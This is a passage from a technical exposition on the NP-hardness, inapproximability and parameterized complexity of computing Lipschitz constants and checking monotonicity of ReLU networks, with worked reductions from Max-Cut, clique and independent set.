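maximise (h₁·σ)² + … + (h_d·σ)², where σ = (σ₁, …, σₙ) and every σₖ is between 0 and 1.

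The given vectors h₁, …, h_d each have n entries. A convex function on a cube reaches its maximum at a corner, so we can take every σₖ to be 0 or 1, which leaves 2ⁿ candidates.

The corresponding network has d inputs, n hidden neurons and no biases. The weight from input j to neuron k is the k-th entry of hⱼ, and every output weight is 1. On a given cell, let σₖ be 1 if neuron k is active and 0 if not. The j-th component of the gradient adds up the weights from input j to the active neurons, which gives hⱼ·σ. The squared length of the gradient is therefore

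(h₁·σ)² + … + (h_d·σ)²,

which is exactly the quantity to maximise. (Scaman and Virmaux's proof calls this sum the norm, but it is the square of the norm.)

Some corner of the cube might still not match any cell. Scaman and Virmaux rule this out by requiring the matrix of the quadratic function to have full rank. The n weighted sums can then take any combination of values, so every choice of active and inactive neurons occurs for some input. The square of the Lipschitz constant therefore equals the maximum of the quadratic function.

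A well-known NP-hard problem, Max-Cut, shows what such a network can encode. The task is to split the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. For a graph with n vertices (n ≥ 2), we can build the network as follows:

- each vertex v gets a neuron and an input y_v, which enters only that neuron, with weight 1/n,
- each edge gets an input, which enters the neuron at one end with weight 1 and the neuron at the other end with weight −1,
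- every output weight is 1.

Each cell splits the vertices into two groups, those with active neurons and those without. Every split occurs in some cell, since y_v can switch neuron v on or off without affecting the other neurons. The gradient component for an edge is 1 or −1 if exactly one of its ends is active, and 0 otherwise. Each active vertex also contributes a component of 1/n. The squared length of the gradient is therefore the number of edges between the groups plus the number of active vertices divided by n². The second term is at most 1/n, so rounding the squared Lipschitz constant down to a whole number gives the largest number of edges between the groups in any split.

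For a triangle, the best split separates one vertex from the other two and cuts two edges. The steepest cells have two active neurons and a squared gradient length of 2 + 2/9 = 20/9. The Lipschitz constant is therefore about 1.49, and its square rounds down to 2, the number of edges cut.

Scaman and Virmaux ask whether the constant is at most ℓ, and a large cut makes the answer "no". Strictly speaking, then, the reduction shows that this question is coNP-hard and that asking whether the constant is greater than ℓ is NP-hard. As with monotonicity, the difference doesn't affect the running time.

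Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of these networks is no easier on a small ball around the origin. Without biases, multiplying an input by a positive number never changes which neurons are active, so every ball around the origin contains part of every cell. The running example still has a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of √20 on a ball of radius 0.001.

### Patterns that never occur

Maximising the gradient's length over all 2ⁿ subsets of neurons can overestimate the Lipschitz constant. Some subsets are never the active set at any input, and their gradients can be longer than any the network actually has. The gradient is easy to write down for any subset, so this maximisation is a simple problem to state over zeros and ones, but solving it is still slow in general.

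If all output weights are 1 and there are no biases, *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) shows that the Euclidean Lipschitz constant is exactly the maximum of ‖s‖₂ over all subsets of neurons, where s is the sum of the subset's weight vectors. Because ReLU(a·x) is the larger of 0 and a·x, the network's output f(x) is at least s·x for every subset and every x, whether or not those neurons are the active ones at x. For the subset with the longest s, let x = s/‖s‖₂. This point is at distance 1 from the origin, f is 0 at the origin, and f(x) ≥ ‖s‖₂, so the Lipschitz constant is at least ‖s‖₂. It cannot be larger, because the gradient in every cell is the sum for some subset.

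The full-rank condition in Scaman and Virmaux's proof is therefore unnecessary. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana also show that the problem remains NP-complete when all first-layer weights are whole numbers and each neuron has at most nine non-zero weights.

The argument fails if some output weights are negative. In the running example, changing the output weights from (1, 1, 1) to (1, −1, 1) gives

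g(x) = ReLU(3x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂).

The cells are the same as before, because output weights have no effect on where neurons switch. The gradients and their Euclidean lengths are:

| Active neurons | Is it a cell? | Gradient of f | Length | Gradient of g | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| first | yes | (3, 1) | 3.16 | (3, 1) | 3.16 |
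| second | yes | (−1, 2) | 2.24 | (1, −2) | 2.24 |
| third | yes | (1, −3) | 3.16 | (1, −3) | 3.16 |
| first and second | yes | (2, 3) | 3.61 | (4, −1) | 4.12 |
| first and third | yes | (4, −2) | 4.47 | (4, −2) | 4.47 |
| second and third | yes | (0, −1) | 1 | (2, −5) | 5.39 |
| all three | no | (3, 0) | 3 | (5, −4) | 6.40 |

For f, the impossible pattern with all three neurons active gives a length of only 3, which is too small to affect the maximum. For g, it gives √41 ≈ 6.40, but the true Lipschitz constant is √29 ≈ 5.39, the value on the steepest real cell. Maximising over all subsets therefore overestimates the Lipschitz constant of g by about 19%.

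The maximum over all subsets can overestimate the true Lipschitz constant by an arbitrarily large factor. Jordan and Dimakis's formula for the identity function is the case K = 1 of (K + 1)x − K·ReLU(x) + K·ReLU(−x), which equals x for every K > 0 and so has Lipschitz constant 1. The pattern with both neurons inactive has no cell, but the maximum still includes its slope of K + 1.

Scaman and Virmaux include every activation pattern without checking whether some input produces it, which gives an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. They base a practical estimator on this bound. Computing the bound exactly is still NP-hard in the Euclidean norm, because it equals the Lipschitz constant for the networks in their reduction.

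For the 1-norm, however, maximising over all subsets is easy when the network has one hidden layer. The dual of the 1-norm is the ∞-norm, so only the gradient's largest component in absolute value matters. For each input, we multiply its weight into each neuron by that neuron's output weight, then add up the positive products and the negative products separately. The maximum is the largest of these totals in absolute value. For f, the first input has products 3, −1 and 1, so its totals are 4 and −1, and the second input has totals 3 and −3. The maximum is therefore 4, which is the correct 1-norm constant.

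So a reduction that uses only output weights of 1, as Scaman and Virmaux's does, cannot prove hardness for p = 1 unless P = NP. For p = 2, choosing the best subset is hard even when every subset has a cell. *Parameterized Complexity of Lₚ-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) extends the hardness result for such networks to every rational p strictly between 1 and infinity. For p = 1, all the difficulty must come from working out which patterns occur.

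### Hardness in every norm

Froese and colleagues prove that computing the L_p-Lipschitz constant of a network with one hidden layer is NP-hard for every p in (0, ∞]. They reduce from Multicolored Clique, the problem of deciding whether a graph whose vertices have k colours contains k vertices, one of each colour, that are all joined to each other.

The network has one input x_c for each colour c, and the value of x_c selects a vertex of that colour. Froese and colleagues give every vertex a whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of vertices have the same sum, as with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 13. The sum of two vertex numbers then identifies the pair.

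For each colour there is a vertex gadget, a function of x_c that is 0 except for a narrow spike of height 1 at the number of each vertex of that colour. A spike at the number ω takes three neurons:

8·ReLU(x − ω + ⅛) − 16·ReLU(x − ω) + 8·ReLU(x − ω − ⅛).

The spike around ω rises with slope 8, falls with slope −8, and is 0 outside the interval from ω − ⅛ to ω + ⅛. Each pair of colours has an edge gadget, which is a function of the sum of the two inputs. It has a wider spike, with slopes 4 and −4, at each sum that corresponds to an edge between those colours. There are T = k + k(k − 1)/2 gadgets in total, and they can all be positive at the same input only if the selected vertices form a clique.

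The last step turns the condition that all gadgets are positive into a condition on steepness. Froese and colleagues add an input y and replace every x_c with x_c + T·y, so that raising y moves all the colour inputs T times as fast. A vertex gadget on a rising slope then contributes 8T to the rate of change with respect to y. An edge gadget depends on two inputs, so it also contributes 4 · 2T = 8T.

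If the graph has a clique, we can set each x_c to 1/16 below the number of its vertex. All T gadgets are then rising, and the output changes with y at rate 8T². A step of size 1 in y alone has length 1 in every p-norm, so the Lipschitz constant is at least 8T² for every p.

If the graph has no clique, each cell has at least one gadget that is 0 on it. Each of the other gadgets contributes a vector whose dual norm is at most 8(T + 1), whatever the norm. The Lipschitz constant is then at most 8(T + 1)(T − 1) = 8T² − 8, so it reaches 8T² exactly when the graph has a clique. The factor T makes the y component so large that the remaining components, whose effect depends on p, cannot raise the constant to 8T² when there is no clique.

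A graph with three vertices of different colours, numbered 1, 2 and 4, has T = 6 and a threshold of 8T² = 288. The network has four inputs and at most 18 hidden neurons. We can compute its Lipschitz constants for the full triangle and for the graph without the edge between 1 and 4:

| Graph | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three edges | 288 | 289.3 | 336 |
| One edge missing | 240 | 241.1 | 280 |

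The triangle reaches the threshold in every norm, and the other graph stays at or below 8T² − 8 = 280.

Values of p below 1 give the same Lipschitz constant as p = 1. For these values, the formula for ‖v‖ₚ does not define a norm, because the triangle inequality fails. But any step h with ‖h‖ₚ ≤ 1 also has 1-norm at most 1, and a step of size 1 along a single axis has length 1 under both measures. The steepest rate is therefore the largest gradient component in absolute value, as for p = 1.

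This theorem applies to the exact constant and does not establish whether an approximate value is easier to find. The number of inputs, k + 1, grows only with the number of colours and not with the size of the graph, so the theorem is relevant to networks with few inputs.

### Lipschitz bounds as monotonicity checks

In the 1-norm, bounding the Lipschitz constant and checking monotonicity are almost the same problem. Let g be any function on a box, and say that g changes at rate at most L in input i if

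|g(x′) − g(x)| ≤ L·(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)

whenever x and x′ differ only in coordinate i and xᵢ ≤ x′ᵢ. Without the absolute value, this is a pair of inequalities:

L·x′ᵢ + g(x′) ≥ L·xᵢ + g(x) and L·x′ᵢ − g(x′) ≥ L·xᵢ − g(x).

A function g changes at a rate of at most L in input xᵢ exactly when L·xᵢ + g and L·xᵢ − g are both monotone in xᵢ.

If this holds for every input, then L is a valid bound in the 1-norm, because we can move from x to y one coordinate at a time. The i-th step changes the output by at most L·|xᵢ − yᵢ|, so the total change is at most L·‖x − y‖₁. Conversely, a 1-norm bound of L also applies to pairs that differ in only one coordinate. Checking a 1-norm bound for a network with d inputs therefore amounts to 2d monotonicity checks. Each check needs only two more neurons per hidden layer than the original network, to carry xᵢ to the output.

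For the running example with L = 4, the four checks are:

| Function | Must be monotone in | Smallest slope in that input |
|---|---|---|
| 4x₁ + f | x₁ | 4 − 1 = 3 |
| 4x₁ − f | x₁ | 4 − 4 = 0 |
| 4x₂ + f | x₂ | 4 − 3 = 1 |
| 4x₂ − f | x₂ | 4 − 3 = 1 |

None of the slopes is negative, so 4 is a valid bound. Any smaller L would make the second slope negative, so the 1-norm constant is exactly 4. In general, one can find the constant by repeatedly halving an interval known to contain it, with 2d monotonicity checks at each step.

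Wurm's proof that monotonicity is in coNP therefore also applies to 1-norm bounds for networks of any depth. A violation of any of the 2d monotonicity claims is a short proof that the bound fails.

Conversely, checking monotonicity reduces to checking a bound on the rate of change. Let U be an upper bound on the absolute value of g's slope in xᵢ, which is easy to compute from the absolute values of the weights. Then g is monotone in xᵢ exactly when its slope in xᵢ stays between 0 and U, or equivalently, when the slope of g − (U/2)·xᵢ stays between −U/2 and U/2. For f in x₁, the weights give U = 3 + 1 + 1 = 5. The slope of f − 2.5x₁ in x₁ ranges from −3.5 to 1.5, which exceeds 2.5 in absolute value, so f is not monotone in x₁. For f + x₁ we can take U = 6. Subtracting 3x₁ gives slopes from −3 to 2, which are within the bound of 3, so f + x₁ is monotone in x₁.

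This becomes a question about the whole 1-norm constant if we rescale the other inputs so that the output changes at a rate of at most U/2 in each. Then only input i can violate the bound. A fast algorithm for 1-norm constants would therefore give one for monotonicity, and vice versa.

Other norms lack such a simple link, because different components can reach their extremes on different cells. In the running example, the largest rates are 4 in the first input and 3 in the second. Combining them gives a Euclidean bound of √(4² + 3²) = 5, but the true constant is 4.47 because no cell has both rates. For the ∞-norm, checking the rate of change along every direction with entries 1 or −1 still gives the exact constant, but there are 2ᵈ such directions.

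The link also provides another route to the hardness of monotonicity for networks with one hidden layer. Let h be the clique network of Froese and colleagues. Its slope in y reaches 8T² on some cell if the graph has a clique, and is otherwise at most 8T(T − 1). So the function

(8T² − 4)·y − h(x, y)

is monotone in y exactly when the graph has no clique. For the three-vertex graph its smallest slope in y is 284 − 288 = −4 with all three edges and 284 − 240 = 44 with one edge missing. This function needs only one hidden layer, so it confirms by a different construction that checking monotonicity is coNP-hard at that depth.

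## Can the Lipschitz constant at least be approximated?

An algorithm approximates the Lipschitz constant L within a ratio α if its answer is always at least L and at most α·L. With a ratio of 2, the algorithm may return any value from 5 to 10 for a network whose true constant is 5. Such an answer would still be useful as an upper bound that cannot be too loose. The ratio may be a fixed number, or it may grow with the size of the network.

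To rule out approximation within a ratio α, one needs a reduction with a gap, which turns "yes" instances of some NP-hard problem into networks with L ≥ k and "no" instances into networks with L < k/α. An algorithm with that approximation ratio would then return at least k for "yes" instances and less than k for "no" instances, and so solve the NP-hard problem. The clique network from the previous section has only a small gap, between 8T² − 8 and 8T², which is a ratio of 1.03 for three colours and 1.0003 for ten.

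### A ratio that grows with the number of inputs

Jordan and Dimakis prove a much larger gap. Assuming ETH, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the Lipschitz constant in the 1-norm or the ∞-norm within a ratio of d^(1−c), where d is the number of inputs and c is any positive constant. For d = 1,000 and c = 0.1, this ratio is about 500. Froese and colleagues, in their paper on zonotopes, cite the theorem as an NP-hardness result, which would mean it requires only P ≠ NP rather than ETH.

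The reduction starts from maximum independent set, the problem of finding the largest set of vertices in a graph with no two of them joined by an edge. The network has one input per vertex. The first hidden layer clamps every input to the range from −1 to 1, using

ψ(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1.

The second hidden layer has one neuron per vertex. For a vertex v with d_v neighbours, it computes

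N_v = ReLU(ψ(x_v) − Σ ψ(x_u) − (d_v + ½)),

where the sum runs over the neighbours u of v. (Jordan and Dimakis use d_v + 1 − ε with a small ε, but ½ is small enough.) The expression inside the ReLU combines d_v + 1 clamped terms, each of which contributes at most 1. It is therefore positive only if x_v is above ½ and every neighbour's input is below −½. Two neighbouring vertices can never both have active neurons, so the vertices with active neurons always form an independent set.

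The output is the sum of all N_v/(d_v + 1). An active neuron contributes a slope of 1/(d_v + 1) in x_v and −1/(d_v + 1) in each neighbour's input, as long as those inputs lie strictly between −1 and 1. The absolute values of these slopes add up to 1. Slopes from different neurons never cancel, because they are all positive for an input above ½ and all negative for an input below −½. The 1-norm of the gradient therefore equals the number of active neurons. Since the 1-norm is the dual of the ∞-norm, the Lipschitz constant in the ∞-norm equals the size of the largest independent set.

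For example, the graph could have three vertices a, b and c, with edges from a to b and from b to c. At the input (0.9, −0.9, 0.9), the neurons for a and c are active and the gradient is (½, −1, ½), whose 1-norm is 2. At (−0.9, 0.9, −0.9), only the neuron for b is active, and the gradient is (−⅓, ⅓, −⅓), whose 1-norm is 1. The Lipschitz constant is 2, the size of the independent set {a, c}.

For the 1-norm, Jordan and Dimakis add one more input that feeds every second-layer neuron. Each active neuron contributes ½ to the slope in that input, so the largest gradient component is half the number of active neurons. The factor of ½ does not affect the ratio.

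These networks are never constant, since a single vertex is an independent set. With n vertices, the ∞-norm constant is a whole number from 1 to n, so the trivial algorithm that always outputs n achieves an approximation ratio of n. The theorem implies that no polynomial-time algorithm does much better.

Jordan and Dimakis also describe d as the length of the network's written description, but their reduction does not support that. The network needs weights for every edge, and a graph with few edges always has a large independent set, so the hard graphs must have close to n² edges. The ratio is therefore closer to the square root of the number of weights.

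### Two hidden layers rule out every ratio

A different reduction removes the limit on the ratio. It uses positivity, the problem of deciding whether a network g has a positive output for some input. Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) prove in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks* that this problem is NP-complete for networks with one hidden layer and no biases.

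They reduce from Positive Cut. An instance is a graph whose edges have whole-number weights, some of them negative. The problem is to decide whether one can split the vertices into two groups so that the edges between the groups have a positive total weight. The network has one input per vertex and computes

g(x) = Σ w_uv·|x_u − x_v|,

with two ReLU neurons for each edge uv. If the inputs are 1 for one group and 0 for the other, g is the total weight of the edges between them.

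If g is positive at any input x, it is also positive at some split. As a threshold t moves from the smallest coordinate of x to the largest, it splits the vertices into those above t and those below. The edge uv connects the two groups over a range of thresholds of length |x_u − x_v|. So g(x) is the integral over t of the total weight between the groups, which can be positive only if that weight is positive for some t.

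A triangle with vertices a, b and c illustrates both outcomes. If the edge ab has weight 1 and the other two have weight −1, then

g = |a − b| − |a − c| − |b − c|,

where the letters also stand for the inputs. By the triangle inequality, this is never positive. If we raise the weight of ab to 2, separating a from the other two vertices gives 2 − 1 = 1, so g is positive somewhere.

Applying one more ReLU to the output of g adds a second hidden layer. If g is never positive, ReLU(g) is 0 everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. Otherwise, ReLU(g) is 0 at the origin and positive at some other point, so its Lipschitz constant is positive. For the triangle with weight 2, the constant is 3 in the 1-norm.

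An algorithm that always returns a value between L and α·L returns 0 exactly when L is 0, so for any finite α it would also decide whether L is positive. As Froese and colleagues state in the zonotope paper, this rules out every multiplicative ratio for every p in (0, ∞]. For the same reason, *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* (Froese, Grillo and Skutella, 2025) rules out constant-factor approximations of a network's largest output over a box.

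### Does this only work for constant networks?

One could object that the argument exploits a degenerate case, because nobody needs a Lipschitz bound for a network that always outputs 0. But a small change to the network removes the degenerate case and keeps most of the hardness. Add a free input y and a large whole number M:

F(x, y) = y + M·ReLU(g(x)).

F is never constant. If g is never positive, F equals y, and its Lipschitz constant is 1 in every norm. If g is positive somewhere, the gradient of g there is a non-zero integer vector, because the weights are integers and there are no biases. The gradient of F then has a component of size at least M, so the Lipschitz constant of F is at least M in every norm.

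Any algorithm with an approximation ratio below M would therefore still decide positivity. Writing M = 2ᵏ takes only k + 1 binary digits, so M can be exponential in the size of the graph while the reduction remains polynomial. For non-constant networks, the hardness result therefore rules out a ratio of 2ⁿ, where n is the number of vertices, but not every finite ratio. Some larger exponential ratio is always achievable, because the number of digits in the weights limits how large and how small a non-zero slope can be.

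The free input y can also be replaced by any network f with at most two hidden layers and a known Lipschitz constant K. The sum f + M·ReLU(g) then has Lipschitz constant K if g is never positive, and at least M − K otherwise. Froese and colleagues use a similar sum in the zonotope paper to show that it is coNP-hard to decide whether a given network with two hidden layers computes a particular known function.

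### One hidden layer

With one hidden layer, it is easy to tell whether the constant is zero. Froese, Grillo and Skutella's test looks at the gradient on any one cell. If it is zero, they cross into a neighbouring cell, which changes the gradient by a multiple of one neuron's weight vector and so makes it non-zero. (If several neurons switch along the same boundary, one must first merge them, since they might cancel.)

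The same idea gives an approximation with a guarantee. Since ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2, any network with one hidden layer is a linear function plus a weighted sum of absolute values. Let c be the gradient of the linear part, and let n be the number of distinct boundaries after merging. Crossing boundary k always changes the gradient by the same vector Jₖ, up to sign. The gradient on every cell is then

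c ± ½J₁ ± … ± ½Jₙ,

so ‖c‖ + ½(‖J₁‖ + … + ‖Jₙ‖), measured in the dual norm, is an upper bound on L that is easy to compute.

This bound is at most n + 1 times too large. Each Jₖ is the difference between two actual gradients, so its norm is at most 2L. If we go far enough in some direction and in its opposite, we reach two cells on opposite sides of every boundary. The average of their gradients is c, so ‖c‖ is at most L. The total is therefore at most L + n·L = (n + 1)L.

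For the network g(x) = ReLU(3x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ + 2x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂) from the previous section, the Euclidean bound is 7.48 and the true constant is 5.39. The ratio is about 1.39, much better than the guaranteed factor of 4. But the guarantee cannot be improved for this bound. A zigzag with slopes 1, −1 and 1 has two boundaries and L = 1, and the bound is 3.

### Thresholds from quadratic programs

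*APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (Li, Liu and You, June 2026) gives two explicit hardness thresholds. A problem is APX-hard if approximating it within some fixed ratio above 1 is NP-hard. A multi-parametric quadratic program minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints, where the problem data depend on a parameter x. Some industrial controllers solve such a program at every time step, with the current state of the plant as x. The best solution is a piecewise linear function of x, so it has a Lipschitz constant, as a ReLU network does.

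The paper's title is about quadratic programs, but its proofs use specific classes of ReLU networks. One proof uses networks with one hidden layer and several outputs, of the form M₁·ReLU(M₂x), to show that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates the Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm within a ratio below √(17/16) ≈ 1.031, unless P = NP. The square root appears because the reduction starts from Max-Cut, whose known hardness threshold is 17/16, and the size of the cut is proportional to the square of the Lipschitz constant, up to a small error.

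The threshold also holds for networks with a single output. Li and colleagues need M₁ to be invertible, so they use a matrix of ones plus a small multiple of the identity. If we keep only one row of ones, we get the Max-Cut network from the previous section without the inputs y_v. This network's Lipschitz constant is exactly the square root of the largest cut. Its output weights are all 1, which makes it convex, so the threshold holds even for convex networks.

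The other proof covers deep networks with one input and one output, and rules out ratios below 22/21 ≈ 1.048. It starts from MAX 2-SAT with n variables. The function 2·min(x, 1 − x) folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half, and composing it with itself n times divides the interval into 2ⁿ pieces, one for each assignment. On each piece, every clause that the assignment satisfies produces an identical spike with slopes ±2ⁿ⁺¹, and every other clause produces 0. The spikes add up, so the Lipschitz constant is 2ⁿ⁺¹ times the largest number of clauses that any assignment satisfies. With three variables and at most five clauses satisfiable at once, the constant would be 16 × 5 = 80.

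Li and colleagues show how to write any ReLU network on a bounded domain as a quadratic program whose solution lists the values of all the network's neurons and its output. They multiply the output by a large factor so that it dominates the Lipschitz constant. This reduction transfers hardness from networks to quadratic programs, but not the reverse.

Neither threshold is the best achievable ratio in general. Froese and colleagues report in the zonotope paper that positivity is NP-hard even for deep networks with one input, so adding a ReLU to the output rules out every finite ratio for these networks too. We can also apply Li and colleagues' scaling step to ReLU(g) from above, which shows that no fixed ratio is achievable for quadratic programs either.

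### Fixed ratios with one hidden layer

Networks with one hidden layer and output weights of both signs also defeat every fixed ratio. The following argument has not been peer reviewed, so we give it in full. It starts from a theorem about learning. Suppose we have T examples, each a vector uⱼ with a label yⱼ of 1 or −1. A linear rule (w, θ) predicts 1 if uⱼ·w + θ is positive and −1 if it is negative. Guruswami and Raghavendra proved in *Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (2006) that, for any fixed ε > 0, two situations are NP-hard to tell apart:

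- some rule gets at least a share 1 − ε of the examples right,
- no rule gets more than a share ½ + ε right.

We build a network whose inputs are w and θ:

f(w, θ) = Σⱼ yⱼ·|δ·(uⱼ·w) + θ|.

The network has two ReLU neurons per example, and its output weights are the labels. On each cell, the slope in θ is the number of examples that the rule (δw, θ) classifies correctly minus the number it misclassifies. A small enough δ makes the slopes in w negligible without changing which rules are available. Reversing the signs of w and θ swaps correct and incorrect answers, so the most negative slope is no larger in size than the most positive one. L is therefore nearly equal, in every norm, to the largest surplus of correct answers over incorrect ones.

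Suppose the examples are the numbers 1, 2 and 3. If their labels are −1, 1 and 1, a threshold between 1 and 2 classifies all three correctly, and L is about 3. If the labels are 1, −1 and 1, no threshold classifies more than two correctly, and L is about 1.

For ε = 0.01, L is at least 0.98T in the first situation and at most about 0.02T in the second, so the two differ by a factor of at least about 49. Smaller values of ε make this factor as large as we like. So unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate L within any fixed ratio for networks with one hidden layer. This doesn't rule out ratios that grow with n, but more slowly than n + 1.

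Adding 0.02T·θ to the same network f shows that even an approximate check of monotonicity is hard. If no rule gets more than 51% of the examples right, the slope in θ is never negative, so the new network is monotone in θ. If some rule gets 99% right, the output somewhere falls at a rate of at least 0.96T, and the weights allow a rate of at most 0.98T. It is therefore NP-hard to distinguish monotone networks from networks that violate monotonicity almost as badly as their weights permit.

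### Additive errors

An additive guarantee limits the difference between the answer and L, rather than the ratio. If the permitted error is a fixed number e for all networks, meeting the guarantee is no easier than computing L to any desired precision. For example, we can multiply the output weights by 1,000, run the algorithm and divide its answer by 1,000, which reduces the error to e/1,000. If all weights are whole numbers, the constants in the 1-norm and ∞-norm are whole numbers too, so rounding an answer with an error below ½ gives the exact value.

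It makes more sense to let the permitted error grow with the weights. The argument with ReLU(g) doesn't rule out such a guarantee, because an answer slightly above 0 could be acceptable whether or not L is 0. But for the learning networks, even a weak guarantee of this kind is NP-hard to achieve. Their Lipschitz constant lies between 0 and about T, so always answering T/2 gives an error of at most about 0.5T. An algorithm that guaranteed an error of at most 0.47T could distinguish a constant of 0.98T from one of 0.02T, and so would solve an NP-hard problem.

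## Do few inputs or a convex network make the problem easy?

Many of the hard networks so far have one input for every variable of a formula or every vertex of a graph. Networks that need a monotonicity check often have far fewer inputs; the COMPAS network had 13. If the difficulty came only from the number of inputs, such networks might be easy to verify.

### Listing every cell

With few inputs, one can list all the cells, as the algorithm of Froese and colleagues does one hidden layer at a time. With d inputs, the n neurons of each layer cut every existing cell into at most about nᵈ smaller ones, so h hidden layers produce at most about n^(hd) cells. The gradients on these cells determine whether the network is monotone and what its Lipschitz constant is.

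The table gives the maximum number of cells for one hidden layer. The last column is an upper bound that assumes the second layer cuts every cell into as many pieces as possible.

| Inputs | One hidden layer, 100 neurons | One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | Two hidden layers, 100 neurons each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 | 500,501 | 2.6 × 10⁷ |
| 3 | 166,751 | 1.7 × 10⁸ | 2.8 × 10¹⁰ |
| 5 | 7.9 × 10⁷ | 8.3 × 10¹² | 6.3 × 10¹⁵ |
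| 10 | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 2.7 × 10²³ | 3.8 × 10²⁶ |

In 2021, Ferlez and Shoukry's *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* used this kind of enumeration to study networks that control machines. They proved that, for a fixed number of inputs, the time to verify a network with one hidden layer grows only polynomially with its number of neurons, and they conclude that verification is not inherently hard as a function of network size. But the degree of the polynomial rises with the number of inputs, as the table shows. They prove a similar result for two-level lattice networks, which compute a maximum of minimums of linear functions. However, they note that such a network may need exponentially more neurons than an ordinary deep network to compute the same function.

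### Fixed-parameter tractability

A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of inputs d if some algorithm solves it in time f(d)·Nᶜ. Here N is the length of the network's description, c is a constant, and f can be any function of d, however fast it grows. Enumeration does not meet this definition because its running time has d in the exponent of n. For d = 10 inputs and n = 1,000 neurons, an algorithm that takes 2ᵈ·n² steps would need about a billion, while enumeration could have to list more than 10²³ cells.

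Researchers use the W-hierarchy, a series of classes called W[1], W[2] and so on, to show that a problem is probably not fixed-parameter tractable. The hierarchy is based on the question of whether a given Boolean circuit with n inputs can output "true" when exactly k of its inputs are true. Trying every choice of k inputs takes about nᵏ steps, and nobody knows an algorithm that takes f(k)·nᶜ steps. W[t] is defined by restricting the question to circuits of bounded depth in which every path from an input to the output passes through at most t gates with three or more inputs. Each class contains the one before it.

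A problem is W[t]-hard if every problem in W[t] reduces to it with a new parameter that depends only on the old one. The reductions from 3-SAT do not meet this condition for d, since they use one network input per variable. Most researchers believe that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable. This assumption implies P ≠ NP and follows from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH).

### One input per colour

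Multicolored Clique, the problem of finding k mutually joined vertices of k different colours, is W[1]-hard in k. The reduction from this problem to computing the Lipschitz constant builds a network with only k + 1 inputs, because extra vertices and edges in the graph add neurons but no inputs.

A simpler version of the network, with only the k colour inputs, handles positivity, the question of whether some input gives a positive output. Its T gadgets each output at most 1, and they all output 1 if the inputs select a clique. If the graph has no clique, then at every input at least one gadget outputs 0, so the sum never exceeds T − 1. Subtracting T − 1 from the sum gives a network that is positive somewhere exactly when a clique exists. For the triangle with vertices numbered 1, 2 and 4, T is 6, and the network's output at (1, 2, 4) is 6 − 5 = 1. If we remove the edge between 1 and 4, one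 gadget drops to 0 and the output becomes 5 − 5 = 0.

Froese and colleagues showed at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, that for networks with one hidden layer, positivity is W[1]-hard in d, and so is computing the exact Lipschitz constant in every p-norm. Finding out whether a network violates monotonicity is also W[1]-hard in d, even with one hidden layer, because the earlier reduction from the clique network to a monotonicity check adds no inputs.

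Under ETH, no algorithm finds cliques in time f(k)·n^o(k), so no algorithm solves these network problems in time f(d)·N^o(d). Enumeration is therefore essentially optimal for a fixed number of hidden layers. Froese and colleagues leave open whether the constant in the exponent can be improved, for example to give a running time of n^(d/2). They also note that the problems are no easier for sparse networks with small weights, since each hidden neuron in their construction has only a few non-zero weights, all of moderate size.

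### More layers, fewer inputs

In September 2026, Froese and colleagues extended these results to deeper networks. With h hidden layers, deciding positivity and computing the exact Lipschitz constant are W[h]-hard in d. For h ≥ 2, the proof starts from the problem of deciding whether setting k variables to true can satisfy a formula with alternating levels of "and" and "or". The network has k main inputs, each holding the index of one true variable. The first hidden layer identifies these variables, and each later layer evaluates roughly one level of the formula.

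The network for the Lipschitz constant also has an input y. The network's slope in y reaches mU if some choice of k true variables satisfies the formula and is at most (m − 1)U otherwise, where m and U are known numbers. Subtracting this network from (m − ½)U·y gives a function that is monotone in y exactly when no such choice exists. Detecting violations of monotonicity is therefore also W[h]-hard.

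The theorem gives a slightly weaker result for approximating the Lipschitz constant within any finite ratio, namely W[h − 1]-hardness for h ≥ 2. The paper's abstract states W[h]-hardness, but the proof does not support that because it applies one more ReLU to the output of a positivity network, which takes up a hidden layer.

Having very few inputs does not make the problem easy if the depth can grow. Froese and colleagues show that positivity is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, because the digits of one number can encode many choices. For example, if the variables are numbered from 0 to 9, the input 274 can stand for variables 2, 7 and 4. One hidden layer finds the leading digit by counting how many of the thresholds 100, 200, …, 900 the input reaches. The network then subtracts 200 and finds the next digit in the same way. After extracting all the digits, it evaluates the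 formula as before.

The result extends to monotonicity with one more input. If g is a positivity network with a single input x, then ReLU(g(x) − ReLU(t)) is monotone in t exactly when g is never positive. Checking monotonicity is therefore coNP-hard for deep networks with only two inputs.

Spreading the digits over several inputs gives a trade-off between depth and dimension. Froese and colleagues use this to prove that, under ETH, no algorithm can reduce the exponent from roughly h·d to h + d.

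### Convex networks and zonotopes

The clique network relies on spikes, which need output weights of both signs. An input-convex network cannot form these spikes because its weights after the first hidden layer are all non-negative, which makes its output a convex function of the input. The minimum of such a function can be found in polynomial time, which raises the question of whether the network's global properties are also easy to check.

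With one hidden layer, the Lipschitz constant has a simple geometric description. We can move each positive output weight c into its neuron, because c·ReLU(a·x) = ReLU(ca·x). Without biases, the network is then

f(x) = ReLU(a₁·x) + … + ReLU(aₙ·x).

ReLU(a·x) is the larger of 0 and a·x, which is also the maximum of λ·(a·x) over all λ between 0 and 1. Adding up the neurons gives

f(x) = the maximum of z·x over all z in Z,

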